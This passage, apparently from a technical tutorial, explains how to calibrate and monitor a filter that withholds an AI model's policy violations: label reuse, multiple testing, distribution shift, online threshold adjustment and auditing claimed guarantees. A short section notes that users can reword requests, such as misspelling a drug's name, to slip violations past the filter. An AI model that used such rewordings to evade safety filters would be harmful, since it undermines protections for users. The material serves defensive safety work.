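Labels are expensive, so a company that has paid for 999 of them will want to use them more than once. It might compare several detectors on them, rewrite the assistant's instructions after reading the violations, or test each new version of the system on the same set. The guarantees described so far assume that the company decided what to test before anyone read the labels.

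### What the company has to fix first

The company has to make these choices without using the calibration labels:

- the detector, the assistant and any prompts they use
- the candidate settings and the order in which to test them
- the loss, including the definition of a violation
- the target, the failure probability and the number of labels
- the groups, if it calibrates by group.

Some breaches are easy to overlook. If the company finds six released violations and then decides that its policy doesn't cover two of them, it has fitted the loss to the sample. Merging a group that failed with one that passed has a similar effect.

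After reading the calibration labels, a developer can still choose freely among settings that were certified together. Under learn-then-test, these are all the settings in the certified set. Under conformal risk control with a monotone loss, they are the selected setting λ̂ and every stricter setting, because a stricter setting cannot raise the loss on any example. Bai and Ramdas prove a more general result for any set of actions certified by the same e-values.

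Reusing calibration data breaks a different step in each proof. The proof for conformal risk control relies on λ* staying the same when the 1,000 examples are shuffled. If the company picks the detector that did best on the first 999, shuffling can put a different example last and may change which detector it picks. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) traces the lost coverage to this asymmetry between the calibration examples and the next one.

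With risk-controlling prediction sets, a bad choice is possible only if the confidence bound fails at one boundary setting, which does not depend on which outputs the company samples. With several detectors there are several boundaries, and a failure at any of them can lead to a bad choice. In learn-then-test, a p-value is valid for a hypothesis fixed in advance, and the correction has to count every hypothesis the company might have tested. The correction therefore does not cover a prompt written after reading the model's errors on the calibration data.

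### How often a bad system passes

Suppose the company has 20 systems, each with a true risk just above 1%, and tests each one on its own independent sample at δ = 5%. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the exact binomial test on 999 outputs, each system passes only 2.9% of the time, but the chance that at least one passes is still about 44%.

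When all 20 systems share one sample, their results tend to agree, because a sample with few violations makes every system more likely to pass. If the systems were identical, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance of at least one false certificate would be 2.9%. If they all released the same violations, making up 0.8% of outputs, and each also released another 0.2% of its own, the chance would be about 10%. The expected number of false certificates is about 0.6 in every case, but with a shared sample they tend to occur together. The company usually doesn't know how much its systems' errors overlap. A Bonferroni correction works for any overlap, but it tests each system at 0.25%, so a system can pass with at most one released violation instead of four.

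Selection also raises the average risk under conformal risk control. Suppose a company calibrates 20 detectors to a 1% target and deploys whichever releases the most traffic. If the detectors are equally good at ranking outputs, the one that releases the most has the loosest cut-off and therefore the highest true risk. If the 20 true risks are independent draws from the Beta(10, 990) distribution, the highest averages about 1.7%.

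### Picking the best of several models

Liang, Zhu and Barber measured this effect with prediction intervals. In one simulation, they fitted linear models to random subsets of 300 features, calibrated every model on the same examples, then used the model with the narrowest intervals. The target error rate was 10%, and they repeated each experiment 5,000 times.

| Models compared | Calibration examples | Error rate |
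|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 11.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 15.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 17.1% |
| 1,600 | 100 | 18.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 20.0% |
| 200 | 600 | 12.1% |

Most of the damage came from the first 50 models, and more labels reduced it. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, prove a limit on the damage. With K models and n independent calibration examples, the error rate is at most α plus

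(√(½ log(2K)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n) / √n

For 200 models and 100 examples, this allows an error rate of nearly 30%, well above the 17.1% in the simulation. For 20 detectors and 999 outputs, it allows 6.3% instead of 1%. The company could subtract the excess from its target beforehand, but then it would need about 28,600 labels for any setting to pass.

Yang and Kuchibhotla also give a simple remedy, which is to choose the model on one part of the data and calibrate it on another. If the company in the running example split its labels in half, conformal risk control would allow four released violations in the second half instead of nine in the full sample. The average risk would still meet the target, but the standard deviation of the true risk would rise from 0.31 to 0.44 percentage points.

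Liang, Zhu and Barber avoid the split by including the next example when choosing the model. For the filter, the company would assume the new output is a violation, add it to the 999 and choose the detector using all 1,000. It would release the output only if that detector's cut-off, also calculated from all 1,000, allowed it. This restores the symmetry that the proof requires. The company must repeat the selection for each new output, but Liang, Zhu and Barber found shortcuts that make this fast for many common scores.

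The methods were compared on protein structure data, with 400 models, 500 calibration examples and 100 repetitions. The target error rate was again 10%.

| Method | Error rate | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Same data for both steps, no correction | 11.9% | 13.56 |
| Same data, with Yang and Kuchibhotla's correction | 0.8% | 19.76 |
| Separate data for selection and calibration | 9.8% | 14.44 |
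| Next example included in the selection | 10.1% | 14.18 |

Ignoring the problem raised the error rate by only about two percentage points here, and the split and symmetric methods both removed that excess with slightly wider intervals. The theoretical correction made the intervals 46% wider because it allows for the worst case.

A company may also want to use different detectors for different outputs. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) calibrates the rule that picks the detector. It converts each detector's scores to ranks, takes the rank from the detector picked for each example, and calibrates on those ranks. The rule can depend on the output but not on the calibration data.

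### Early stopping

Neural networks are often trained with *early stopping*, which means checking successive versions on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Calibrating on the same held-out data reuses the data that selected the model, but the harm can be very small. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, tested this on image classification, outlier detection and several prediction tasks, using 200 to 2,000 examples in total. Reusing the data without correction performed about as well as their own valid method.

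One likely reason is that successive versions of a network make similar errors, so the selected version is less likely to have been chosen because it happened to do well on the calibration data. Early stopping also picks the version with the lowest prediction loss, not the one with the most permissive threshold.

Liang, Zhou and Sesia still recommend the valid method where possible, because the shortcut can fail. Their method includes the next example when choosing the version, much as Liang, Zhu and Barber do. It requires storing the candidate versions, which they estimate takes about 10 gigabytes for 100 versions of a common image model. It doesn't need a third split, which leaves more data for training.

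### Changing the target after seeing the results

Reporting a different target is harmless if the setting was fixed in advance. If that setting releases five violations among 999 outputs, the company can report the 95% upper bound of 1.05%, even if it had hoped for 1%. Reporting a different target becomes a problem when the data also determine the setting, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

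One remedy is to name a few targets beforehand. With targets of 1%, 2% and 3%, the company can divide δ by three, find the most permissive setting for each target, and choose among them after seeing how much each setting withholds. Dividing δ reduces the number of released violations allowed at the 1% target from four to three.

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) allows any target. It uses a confidence band, a margin around the observed distribution of scores that, like the bound of Nguyen and colleagues, holds at every threshold at once. With 999 outputs and δ = 5%, a standard band adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed rate. If 2% of the outputs are labelled violations that a threshold releases, the upper bound is 5.9%, so the band is useful for targets of perhaps 10% but not 1%.

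E-values are a third option because, as Bai and Ramdas note, they stay valid when the company chooses the significance level δ after seeing the data. In a test of one setting, the company certifies the setting if the e-value is at least 1/δ, so an e-value of 12.5 would allow a certificate at δ = 8%. Suppose we charge the company 1/δ for each false certificate and nothing otherwise. The charge never exceeds the e-value, and the e-value averages at most 1 when the setting is too risky, so the average charge is at most 1 however the company picks δ. A p-value of 8% would not justify choosing δ = 8% afterwards, because the average charge would be infinite if the company always set δ equal to its p-value.

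In conformal prediction, the target α itself is a significance level, so e-values can handle a changing target too. For the filter, the company can give each violation a positive number that is larger when the detector scores it as safer, and give each acceptable output zero. It supposes that the new output is a violation and calculates

e = 1,000 × (the new output's number) / (the total over all 1,000 outputs)

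These e-values average 1 over the 1,000 outputs, so by exchangeability the next violation's e-value averages at most 1. The company releases the output if e is at least 1/α. This means the new output's number must be at least a tenth of the total at a 1% target, and at least a twentieth at 2%. At most ten of the 1,000 outputs can meet the 1% condition, and usually fewer do, so this rule withholds more outputs than ordinary conformal risk control. Its guarantee is also different. If each released violation counts as a loss of 1/α, the average loss per output is at most 1, but the error rate among outputs released under one particular α may be higher than that α.

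### Recalibrating after each update

A company that retrains its detector every month may want to recalibrate on the same 999 outputs each time. This is safe only if the new detector has not learned from those outputs.

*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of decisions in which each threshold determines which cases reach the next stage. If the scores stay fixed, reusing the calibration cases causes only a small error. In one constructed example with 40 cases and two thresholds that should each pass half the cases, a new case passed both 24.4% of the time instead of 25%. The error arises because the case that set the first threshold stays in the sample for the second. Dropping that case and adjusting the ranks to match makes the guarantee exact again.

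Refitting the scores on old calibration cases is much worse, because the new model may have memorised them. Yang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the threshold must be one rank stricter for each reused case. If the company retrained its detector on the old 999 outputs and then calibrated on those plus 999 fresh ones, it could still allow only nine released violations among all 1,998, so the old labels would add nothing to the certificate. With no fresh labels at all, only the fallback setting is safe in every case.

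The company can remedy this by drawing a fresh calibration sample after each refit. It can reuse that sample for several stages until the next refit. In a simulated inventory problem with three stages, fresh samples gave a final success rate of 81.98% against a target of 81.82%, and reduced average costs by 5.5% compared with a Bonferroni baseline. The main drawback is the labelling, since 12 monthly updates with 999 labels each require 11,988 labels.

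In *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) use each new example to help calibrate the current model, then add it to the training data. To judge a new output, the company compares it with each past example using the detector as it was just before that example joined the training data. At a nominal 1% target with 999 past examples, the filter releases the output only if at most nine of those examples were violations that scored no higher than it did.

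Cheng and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most 2α no matter how the company updates the model, as long as the stream of examples is exchangeable. To guarantee a rate of at most 1%, the company would calibrate to 0.5%, which allows four such violations instead of nine. The bound gets closer to α if the model changes only slightly with each update. The company never has to set labels aside, but it must keep every earlier version of the detector and score each new output with all of them.

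### Adding labels until the test passes

If a system narrowly fails, the company may want to label more outputs and test again. If it runs the exact binomial test on 999 outputs and, after a failure, on a total of 1,999, a system with a true risk just above the 1% limit passes about 5.6% of the time instead of at most 5%. This increase is small, but if the company keeps labeling and retesting indefinitely, such a system is almost certain to pass eventually.

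The betting scheme used in adaptive learn-then-test removes this problem. The company starts with $1 and a fixed stake of 0.6. At a 1% target, each released violation multiplies its money by 0.406, and every other output multiplies it by 1.006. If the risk is above 1%, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the company can label outputs indefinitely and certify the setting if the money reaches $20.

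With no released violations, the test can pass after 501 outputs. Each violation adds about 152 outputs, so the test can pass with three violations after 956 and with four after 1,108. The exact test for a fixed sample allows four violations among 999 outputs, so for a single setting, being able to stop at any time requires about 100 extra labels. The company still has to fix the system, the setting and the stake rule before it starts, because a new prompt would need a new bet.

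### Reporting only selected cases

A company might calibrate on all its outputs and then cite the certificate for only some of them, such as the answers it publishes on a help page. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, coverage among selected cases can be far below the promised level. If the error rate over all outputs is 1%, the rate among a selected 5% could be as high as 20%.

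In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) calibrate on a subset of the data chosen to match the selection. If the company publishes an answer based only on its topic and length, it can apply the same rule to the calibration set and use only the outputs that pass. If it publishes the 100 most-read answers each week, whether an output is selected depends on the others. The company then swaps each calibration output with the new one and keeps it only if it would have been selected in the new output's place. The kept outputs are exchangeable with the new one, given that it was selected.

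This reduces the sample. If the rule selects 5% of outputs, only about 50 of the 999 remain, and the company would need to label about 1,980 outputs to get the 99 selected ones that conformal risk control requires at a 1% target.

### Limiting what developers can learn from the labels

Developers can't always list every candidate in advance, because they often decide what to try next after seeing a failure. Instead, a separate team can keep the labels and report only "pass" or "fail". Suppose developers may submit up to 20 systems and must stop at the first pass. Whenever they design a new system, all they know about the calibration data is that every earlier system failed. That history is the same for every calibration sample on which the earlier systems all fail, so the list of 20 is in effect fixed from the start. Testing each system at 0.25% keeps the total chance of a false certificate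 to at most 5%.

This works only if the team reveals nothing else. If it also reports scores or shows the developers some of the errors, the next system can depend on the sample in many more ways.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues developed a more flexible version called the reusable holdout. Developers estimate a quantity on their training data, and the system compares the result with the same estimate on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training estimate. If not, it returns the held-out estimate with random noise added and counts the query against a limit. This lets developers ask many questions while learning little about individual held-out examples. The noise makes the method hard to use for rare violations, since an error of even half a percentage point is large next to a 1% target.

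### One correction for every comparison

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) puts every planned comparison into one family. It tests, on CIFAR-10 images, which of five scores best predicts when an image classifier is wrong, so that the system can decline to answer. The scores include the classifier's *entropy*, which is high when it spreads its probability over many classes, and the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its predicted class.

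1. Train the classifier on 45,000 images and choose the best training checkpoint on another 2,000.
2. Use 1,000 more to calculate typical features for each class, and 1,000 more to fit the combined scores and set 21 candidate thresholds per score.
3. List every combination of five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration budgets (250, 500 and 1,000 labels), which gives 315 rules.
4. Only then use the calibration labels. For each rule, calculate an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate among answered images, with a failure probability of 5%/315, or about 0.016%.
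5. For each score and budget, choose the rule that answers the most calibration images among those with at least 20 answers and a bound within the target.
6. Evaluate the chosen rules on 10,000 test images that played no part in the earlier steps.

All 315 bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, so Gogulapati can compare scores, thresholds and budgets freely. The same bounds apply to the 5% and 10% targets, so using both adds no tests. Because the bounds cover all three budgets, a company following this protocol could also stop at 250 labels if a rule passed, or continue to 500 or 1,000.

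The table gives the share of test images answered at the 5% target.

| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Highest class probability, entropy and distance combined | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance alone | None | None | 62.0% |

The correction noticeably loosens the error bound. The chosen entropy rule made 15 errors on 846 answered calibration images, which gives an upper bound of 4.0%. If it had been the only rule, fixed in advance, the bound would have been about 2.7%. Its error rate on the test images was 2.05%. The correction also raises the minimum sample size. A rule in this family that makes no errors needs at least 171 answered images to certify a 5% target, compared with 59 for a single test. For a 1% target, it needs at least 871, compared with 299. Gogulapati notes that a smaller family or a valid sequential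 test might certify more answers, but did not try either.

The results come from one training run on one set of images, so they are weak evidence of which score is best in general. The protocol also depends on following the steps in order. Gogulapati recorded cryptographic fingerprints of the model and configuration so that others can check that the files have not changed, but acknowledges that the saved results cannot fully prove the order of events. Any change prompted by the test results would need fresh data.

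The same approach works for a whole AI agent. In *CP-AGENT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) declared five versions of a programming agent before calibration, fixing each one's prompts, tools, sampling settings and stored memory. They divided a total failure probability of 10% among the versions, the steps and the types of bound. When the agent had five attempts, this left 0.05% for each basic bound on the rate of accepting a wrong program at a given step. To certify a rate of at most 10% at that level, a version needs 73 problems with no wrong program accepted, compared with 22 for a single test at δ = 10%. The agent normally learns from experience, so to keep it from changing during evaluation, they made its memory read-only and wrote new experiences to a separate log.

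## When deployment differs from the calibration data

Every guarantee so far requires the next output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs. Deployment can break this condition in several ways.

- **The mix of inputs changes.** Engineering firms sign up for the assistant, and technical requests grow from 10% to 40% of traffic.
- **The rule linking inputs to violations changes.** A regulator recalls a medicine, so outputs that recommend it become violations.
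- **The company updates the model.** The new assistant words bad advice more politely, and the detector gives it lower scores.
- **People adapt to the filter.** Users discover that misspelling a drug's name gets an answer through.
- **The deployed system changes which situations arise.** The assistant starts suggesting follow-up questions, which lead to topics that no calibration conversation reached.

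Several of these changes can happen together. In medical diagnosis, for example, the share of patients with a disease can change at the same time as a mutation changes its symptoms (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

### Reweighting for a new mix of requests

The first kind of change is the easiest to correct. Suppose violations make up 2% of the assistant's outputs on routine requests and 10% on technical ones. If technical requests grow from 10% to 40% of traffic, the overall violation rate before filtering rises from 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, even though the rate for each kind of request is unchanged. If the filter releases the same share of violations for both kinds of request, a threshold with a true risk of 1% under the old mix has a risk of about 1.9% under the new one.

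The company can correct for this without new labels by giving each calibration output a weight:

w(x) = (density of x in the new traffic) / (density of x in the old traffic)

Here the weight depends only on the type of request. It is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for routine requests and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for technical ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues use these weights in a modified version of conformal risk control. For a new output x, the threshold is

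λ̂(x) = the smallest λ for which (Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)B) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α

where the sums run over the n calibration examples. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule.

The proof changes in only one place. Each of the n + 1 examples now has a chance of being last that is proportional to its weight, rather than an equal chance, because the new request is more likely to be technical than a calibration request. The expected loss of the last example is therefore a weighted average, which the rule keeps at or below α.

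Suppose the 999 calibration outputs include 899 routine and 100 technical outputs. When the new output is routine, the weights of the released violations can total at most 9.33, which allows two technical and two routine violations. When the new output is technical, the weights can total at most about 6.03, which allows one technical and three routine violations. Technical outputs therefore have a stricter threshold, which a company can use for all outputs if it wants a single threshold.

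Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this effect. It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is about 500, half the original sample. If technical requests had grown from 1% of traffic to 40%, it would be about 61.

High-probability methods need a different correction, because the exact binomial bound does not apply to weighted losses. One option is to keep all the technical outputs and a random sixth of the routine ones, so that the sample has the new mix. This leaves only about 250 of the 999 outputs, too few to certify a 1% target with δ = 5%.

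Weighting is valid only if the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same after the change. Using just two weights also requires the mix of technical requests to stay the same. If the new customers ask harder technical questions, the two weights are wrong. If they ask for something that never appeared in the old traffic, the ratio is infinite and reweighting the old labels cannot help.

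If the company does not know the new mix, it can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell recent unlabelled inputs from calibration inputs. The classifier's odds that an input is recent are proportional to that input's weight, and the unknown constant of proportionality cancels out of the formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest this approach but leave its analysis to future work.

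Aldirawi and colleagues show that at any fixed setting, errors in the weights change the estimated risk by at most B times the average absolute error. This limit can be very loose. If the company puts the technical share at 30% when it is really 40%, its weights are off by 0.2 on average, so the limit is 20 percentage points. But a filter that the company believes has a 1% risk would have a risk of only about 1.2%, again assuming that it releases the same share of both kinds of violation.

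Calibrating routine and technical requests separately avoids the weights. If the error rate is at most 1% within each type, it is at most 1% under any mix of the two. With 100 technical outputs in the calibration sample, conformal risk control then requires a filter that releases none of the violations among them, so separate calibration makes the filter stricter.

### A penalty for changes of unknown size

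Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove a bound that holds for any kind of change. The company gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, usually with more weight on recent examples. It then picks

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α

For a monotone loss between 0 and B, the expected loss on the next example is at most

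α + B · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1)

The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when example i and the next example are swapped. It is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, and so is the penalty.

For the change in technical requests, each dᵢ is 0.3, so with equal weights the bound on the error rate is about 31%. The true rate cannot exceed 4%, because no type of request became more than four times as common. The bound is loose because total variation counts every difference between the old and new data, including differences unrelated to violations. If all the assistant's users switched from English to Spanish, the distance would be 1 even if the error rate stayed the same.

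The company can rarely calculate the penalty, because the distance depends on the distribution of future inputs and their labels, which the company has not seen. Farinhas and colleagues suggest bounding the distance with an assumption, such as a maximum rate of drift over time, which leads to weights that shrink by a constant factor as calibration examples age.

One experiment reduces the weight by 1% for each step back in time. At a 1% target, that would make calibration impossible because the weights always total less than 99, so the allowance for the next example alone exceeds 1%, however many labels the company collects. Reducing the weights by 0.1% per step gives the 999 outputs a total weight of about 631, and the weights of the released violations can total up to 5.3. Slower decay allows a more permissive threshold but relies more on old data.

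### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

If the company learns the true label soon after each output, it can keep correcting the threshold instead of trying to measure the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for prediction sets. It replaces the fixed error target α with a working target αₜ, updated after each example:

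αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. An error lowers the working target, which makes the next set larger. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the idea to any bounded loss by adjusting the setting directly. For the filter, the rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(Lₜ − α)

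With γ = 0.05 and a 1% target, each released violation raises λ by 0.0495, and each output without one lowers it by 0.0005. It therefore takes 99 outputs without a released violation to offset one.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Suppose the company never lets λ fall below 0. Since the filter releases nothing once λ reaches 1, λ can never go much above 1 either. The total upward movement is therefore limited, and in any stretch of T outputs, the number of released violations is at most 1% of T plus 21. Over 10,000 outputs, that means at most 121. The argument makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if someone chooses the inputs to cause errors. (The constant that Feldman and colleagues give in their main text appears to omit a division by the step size.)

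The guarantee allows bad stretches because it limits only an average over time. After a quiet period in which λ has fallen to 0, the filter could release 21 violations in a row before it shut. A smaller step size makes the threshold steadier but allows longer bursts, about 200 violations with γ = 0.005. A useless policy can also meet the long-run limit. If 5% of outputs are violations, a filter that releases everything on one day in five and nothing on the other four has an average violation rate of 1%.

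Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which a fixed target clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over moving two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 90% chance of success. Feldman and colleagues predicted a range of possible distances for each pixel in road images. Across 2,000 images, the ranges contained the true distance 80.00% of the time, matching the target, but they were 18 metres wide on average, which is a lot of uncertainty for driving.

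The 2021 paper also proves a guarantee over shorter periods, but only under strong assumptions, such as knowing the size of the shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls these assumptions unrealistic and drops them, giving a bound that adapts to the size of the shift.

All these methods need labels soon after the model produces its outputs. If reviewers take a day to label an output, the filter cannot react to anything that happens that day. If they label a random 1% of outputs, the limit of 21 extra violations applies only to the labelled sample, which corresponds to about 2,100 across all outputs.

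### Monitoring the deployed threshold

A company that prefers a fixed threshold can monitor its error rate and step in when it rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the monitor should react only to an increase in risk, because many changes in the data are harmless.

1. Calculate an upper bound on the model's risk from the original labelled sample, and choose how large an increase to tolerate.
2. As labels arrive from deployment, keep updating a lower bound on the current risk. This bound must be a *confidence sequence*, meaning that it holds at all times together with a stated probability.
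3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

If the risk never rises by more than the tolerated amount, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however often the company checks. The company can also test against a fixed limit, such as 1%. When the data keep drifting, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can delay detecting a recent problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each time point to detect changes sooner.

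For a fixed 1% limit, the company can reverse the betting test it used for certification, so that violations now make money. Each released violation doubles the money, and every other output multiplies it by 98/99, or about 0.99. The alarm goes off when $1 has grown to $20. This takes about 850 labels on average if the risk is 2% from the start, and about 130 if it is 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

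Suppose the assistant produces a million outputs a day and reviewers label a random 1,000 of them. Detecting a rise to 2% takes most of a day, during which the system releases about 17,000 violations. Even if there is no alarm, the risk could be above 1%, because the test may not have enough labels yet. After an alarm, the company still has to find the cause and recalibrate, and the usual limits on reusing labels apply.

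Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests need labels, though the labels can arrive late or in batches. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model that predicts which inputs will cause large errors. The method raises an alarm if the share of such inputs grows. To limit false alarms, it assumes that the share of inputs with small errors that the second model wrongly flags does not rise in deployment. This held approximately in the paper's tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, even though the second model predicted the size of errors poorly.

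Even under that assumption, the monitor can miss a harmful change. If users discover a new kind of violation that both the detector and the second model classify as safe, the error rate can rise without any increase in flagged inputs. A small random sample of human labels would protect against this.

### When the calibrated system changes its own data

Updating a model changes its outputs, so labels for the old outputs no longer describe the new ones directly. But a company that knows how likely each version is to give each answer can calculate the weights exactly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a new system may depart from an old one. They call the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a *policy*. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is already at most α, and a new policy π that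 performs better but may be riskier. It deploys a mixture of the two:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x))

β limits how much more often the system can take a given action than the safe policy did. Raising β moves the system from the safe policy to the new one.

Suppose a company's old assistant answers technical questions with full instructions 10% of the time, and its new one does so 80% of the time. Both give a short overview otherwise. Full instructions break the rules in 5% of cases and overviews in 0.2%, but the company does not know these rates.

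| β | Answers with full instructions | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 4.0% |

To find the limit, the company starts with a small β and raises it step by step. At each step, it reweights the labelled answers from the old assistant to match the mixture and adds an allowance for the next answer. It stops at the last β before the total exceeds the target. With unlimited data, it would stop at 0.4 for a 1% target. In later rounds, the labelled data come from several earlier policies, each of which depended on the data before it, and the weights have to account for that.

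The calibrated β changes the policy, not the loss on a given answer, so the monotonicity argument does not apply. Prinster and colleagues instead prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced. At a 1% target, an average change of just 1% in β nearly doubles the limit, to 2%. The theorem also requires that the mix of situations stay the same and that the company use exact weights. Exact weights involve every possible ordering of the data, which is impractical to calculate, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

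Two experiments tested the method with limits far looser than 1%. In the first, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task where many sequences are infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. The method kept the share near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In the second, a model chose which data points to learn from, with a 20% limit on choosing forbidden ones. The method met this limit on all three datasets while prediction errors fell.

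The paper also tests a related method that adjusts an ordinary threshold. In this test, the system removes doubtful claims from medical answers. The method kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as learn-then-test. But its guarantee requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, and this loss does not, because the share of false claims jumps whenever the system removes a claim.

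Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, approximate the original method's weights more accurately and add a safety margin so that the deployed policy's risk stays below the target with high probability. In tests on cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions, the risk stayed within the target at least as often as they specified. The guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it assumes that every policy gives every action some minimum probability.

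Both methods correct for changes in the system's behavior, but not for changes that behavior causes in the inputs it receives. For example, if the system's fuller instructions lead users to ask more dangerous follow-up questions, the distribution of inputs changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Attackers who search for failures

Someone who sends hundreds of ordinary requests will probably see a violation even at a 1% error rate. Attackers succeed more often because they learn from each attempt and can repeat and share any wording that works.

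Weighting cannot correct for attacks, because the wording that succeeds may never have appeared in the calibration data. The penalty of Farinhas and colleagues can then be as large as B, which makes the bound useless. Monitoring responds only after reviewers have labelled some of the successful attacks. Online adjustment keeps its long-run average guarantee against an attacker, but by tightening the filter for everyone, so someone who keeps finding violations that pass can force the system to withhold most of its answers.

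Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a guarantee against attacks that the company lists in advance. For example, the company could test 20 rewordings of each calibration request and set the loss to 1 if the filter releases a violation for any of them. Conformal risk control then limits the chance that any of those 20 rewordings succeeds on a random new request. The guarantee does not cover other rewordings, or an attacker who also chooses the request. None of these methods limits the probability that a person who keeps searching will find a violation that the filter releases.

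## Checking a claimed guarantee

A customer who buys the assistant may get only one sentence from the company, such as "Our filter keeps violations below 1% with 95% confidence." Six questions can help the customer work out what to conclude from that claim.

1. What counts as an error, and what is the denominator? One percent of all outputs and one percent of released outputs are different claims.
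2. What is one example, and which population do the examples come from? A certificate for single outputs in March traffic does not cover whole conversations or a model released in June.
3. Does the guarantee hold on average or with a stated probability? A calibration rule that uses δ points to a high-probability guarantee. A rule that adds B/(n + 1) and has no δ points to an expectation guarantee.
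4. What did the company fix before anyone read the labels, and how many systems did it test?
5. How often does the system act? A filter that releases almost nothing can meet any target.
6. What happens if no setting passes? The company might release nothing, or it might quietly use an uncertified threshold.

The fourth question matters because δ limits the chance that a calibration attempt certifies a setting that is too risky. It doesn't limit the chance that a particular certificate is wrong, because the attempts also include those that certify nothing. Suppose 100 companies each test one filter with a true risk just above 1%, using 999 outputs and the exact binomial test. About three filters pass, and all of their certificates are wrong.

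Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, also report the attempts that failed to produce a certificate. They used learn-then-test, with δ = 10%, to set thresholds for models that allow or block inputs and keep or discard documents. They made 282 attempts, one for each combination of 47 model-dataset pairs and six target error rates, and 153 produced certificates. The measured selective error rate exceeded the target for 12 of those certificates. Because δ applies to attempts, the rate to compare with it is 12 out of 282, or 4.3%. The share of certificates that exceeded their target is higher, at 7.8%. The comparison with δ is only a rough check, because the attempts share six calibration sets and the test error rates are noisy. At a 5% target, only 10 of the 47 pairs got a certificate.

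### What repeated tests should show

Researchers often check a method by repeatedly splitting labelled data at random into calibration and test sets. For an expectation guarantee, the measured risk averaged over the splits should be at most α. For a high-probability guarantee, the true risk should exceed α in at most a fraction δ of calibration draws. The table shows what to expect in the running example if each calibration draw is followed by a test on 1,000 fresh outputs.

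| Method | Average true risk | Draws with true risk above 1% | Tests that measure more than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 1.00% | 46% | 41% |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.50% | 3% | 6% |

Both methods meet their guarantees here. Someone who expected conformal risk control to stay below 1% in 95% of tests would wrongly conclude that it had failed. Test noise also makes the exact bound look worse than it is. With only 200 test outputs, about 10% of its tests would measure a risk above 1%, although the true risk would exceed 1% in only 3% of draws.

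A single test result above α therefore refutes neither guarantee. In one of Messoudi and Mansar's tests, a model certified at 15% had a measured error rate of 16.6%. Their figures imply about 44 errors among 265 discarded documents, and a true rate of exactly 15% would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time. Finding 16 released violations in 1,000 fresh outputs would be stronger evidence. The company would then have good reason to think its threshold was too loose, and should tighten it. The method could still be sound, because a high-probability guarantee allows for some bad draws.

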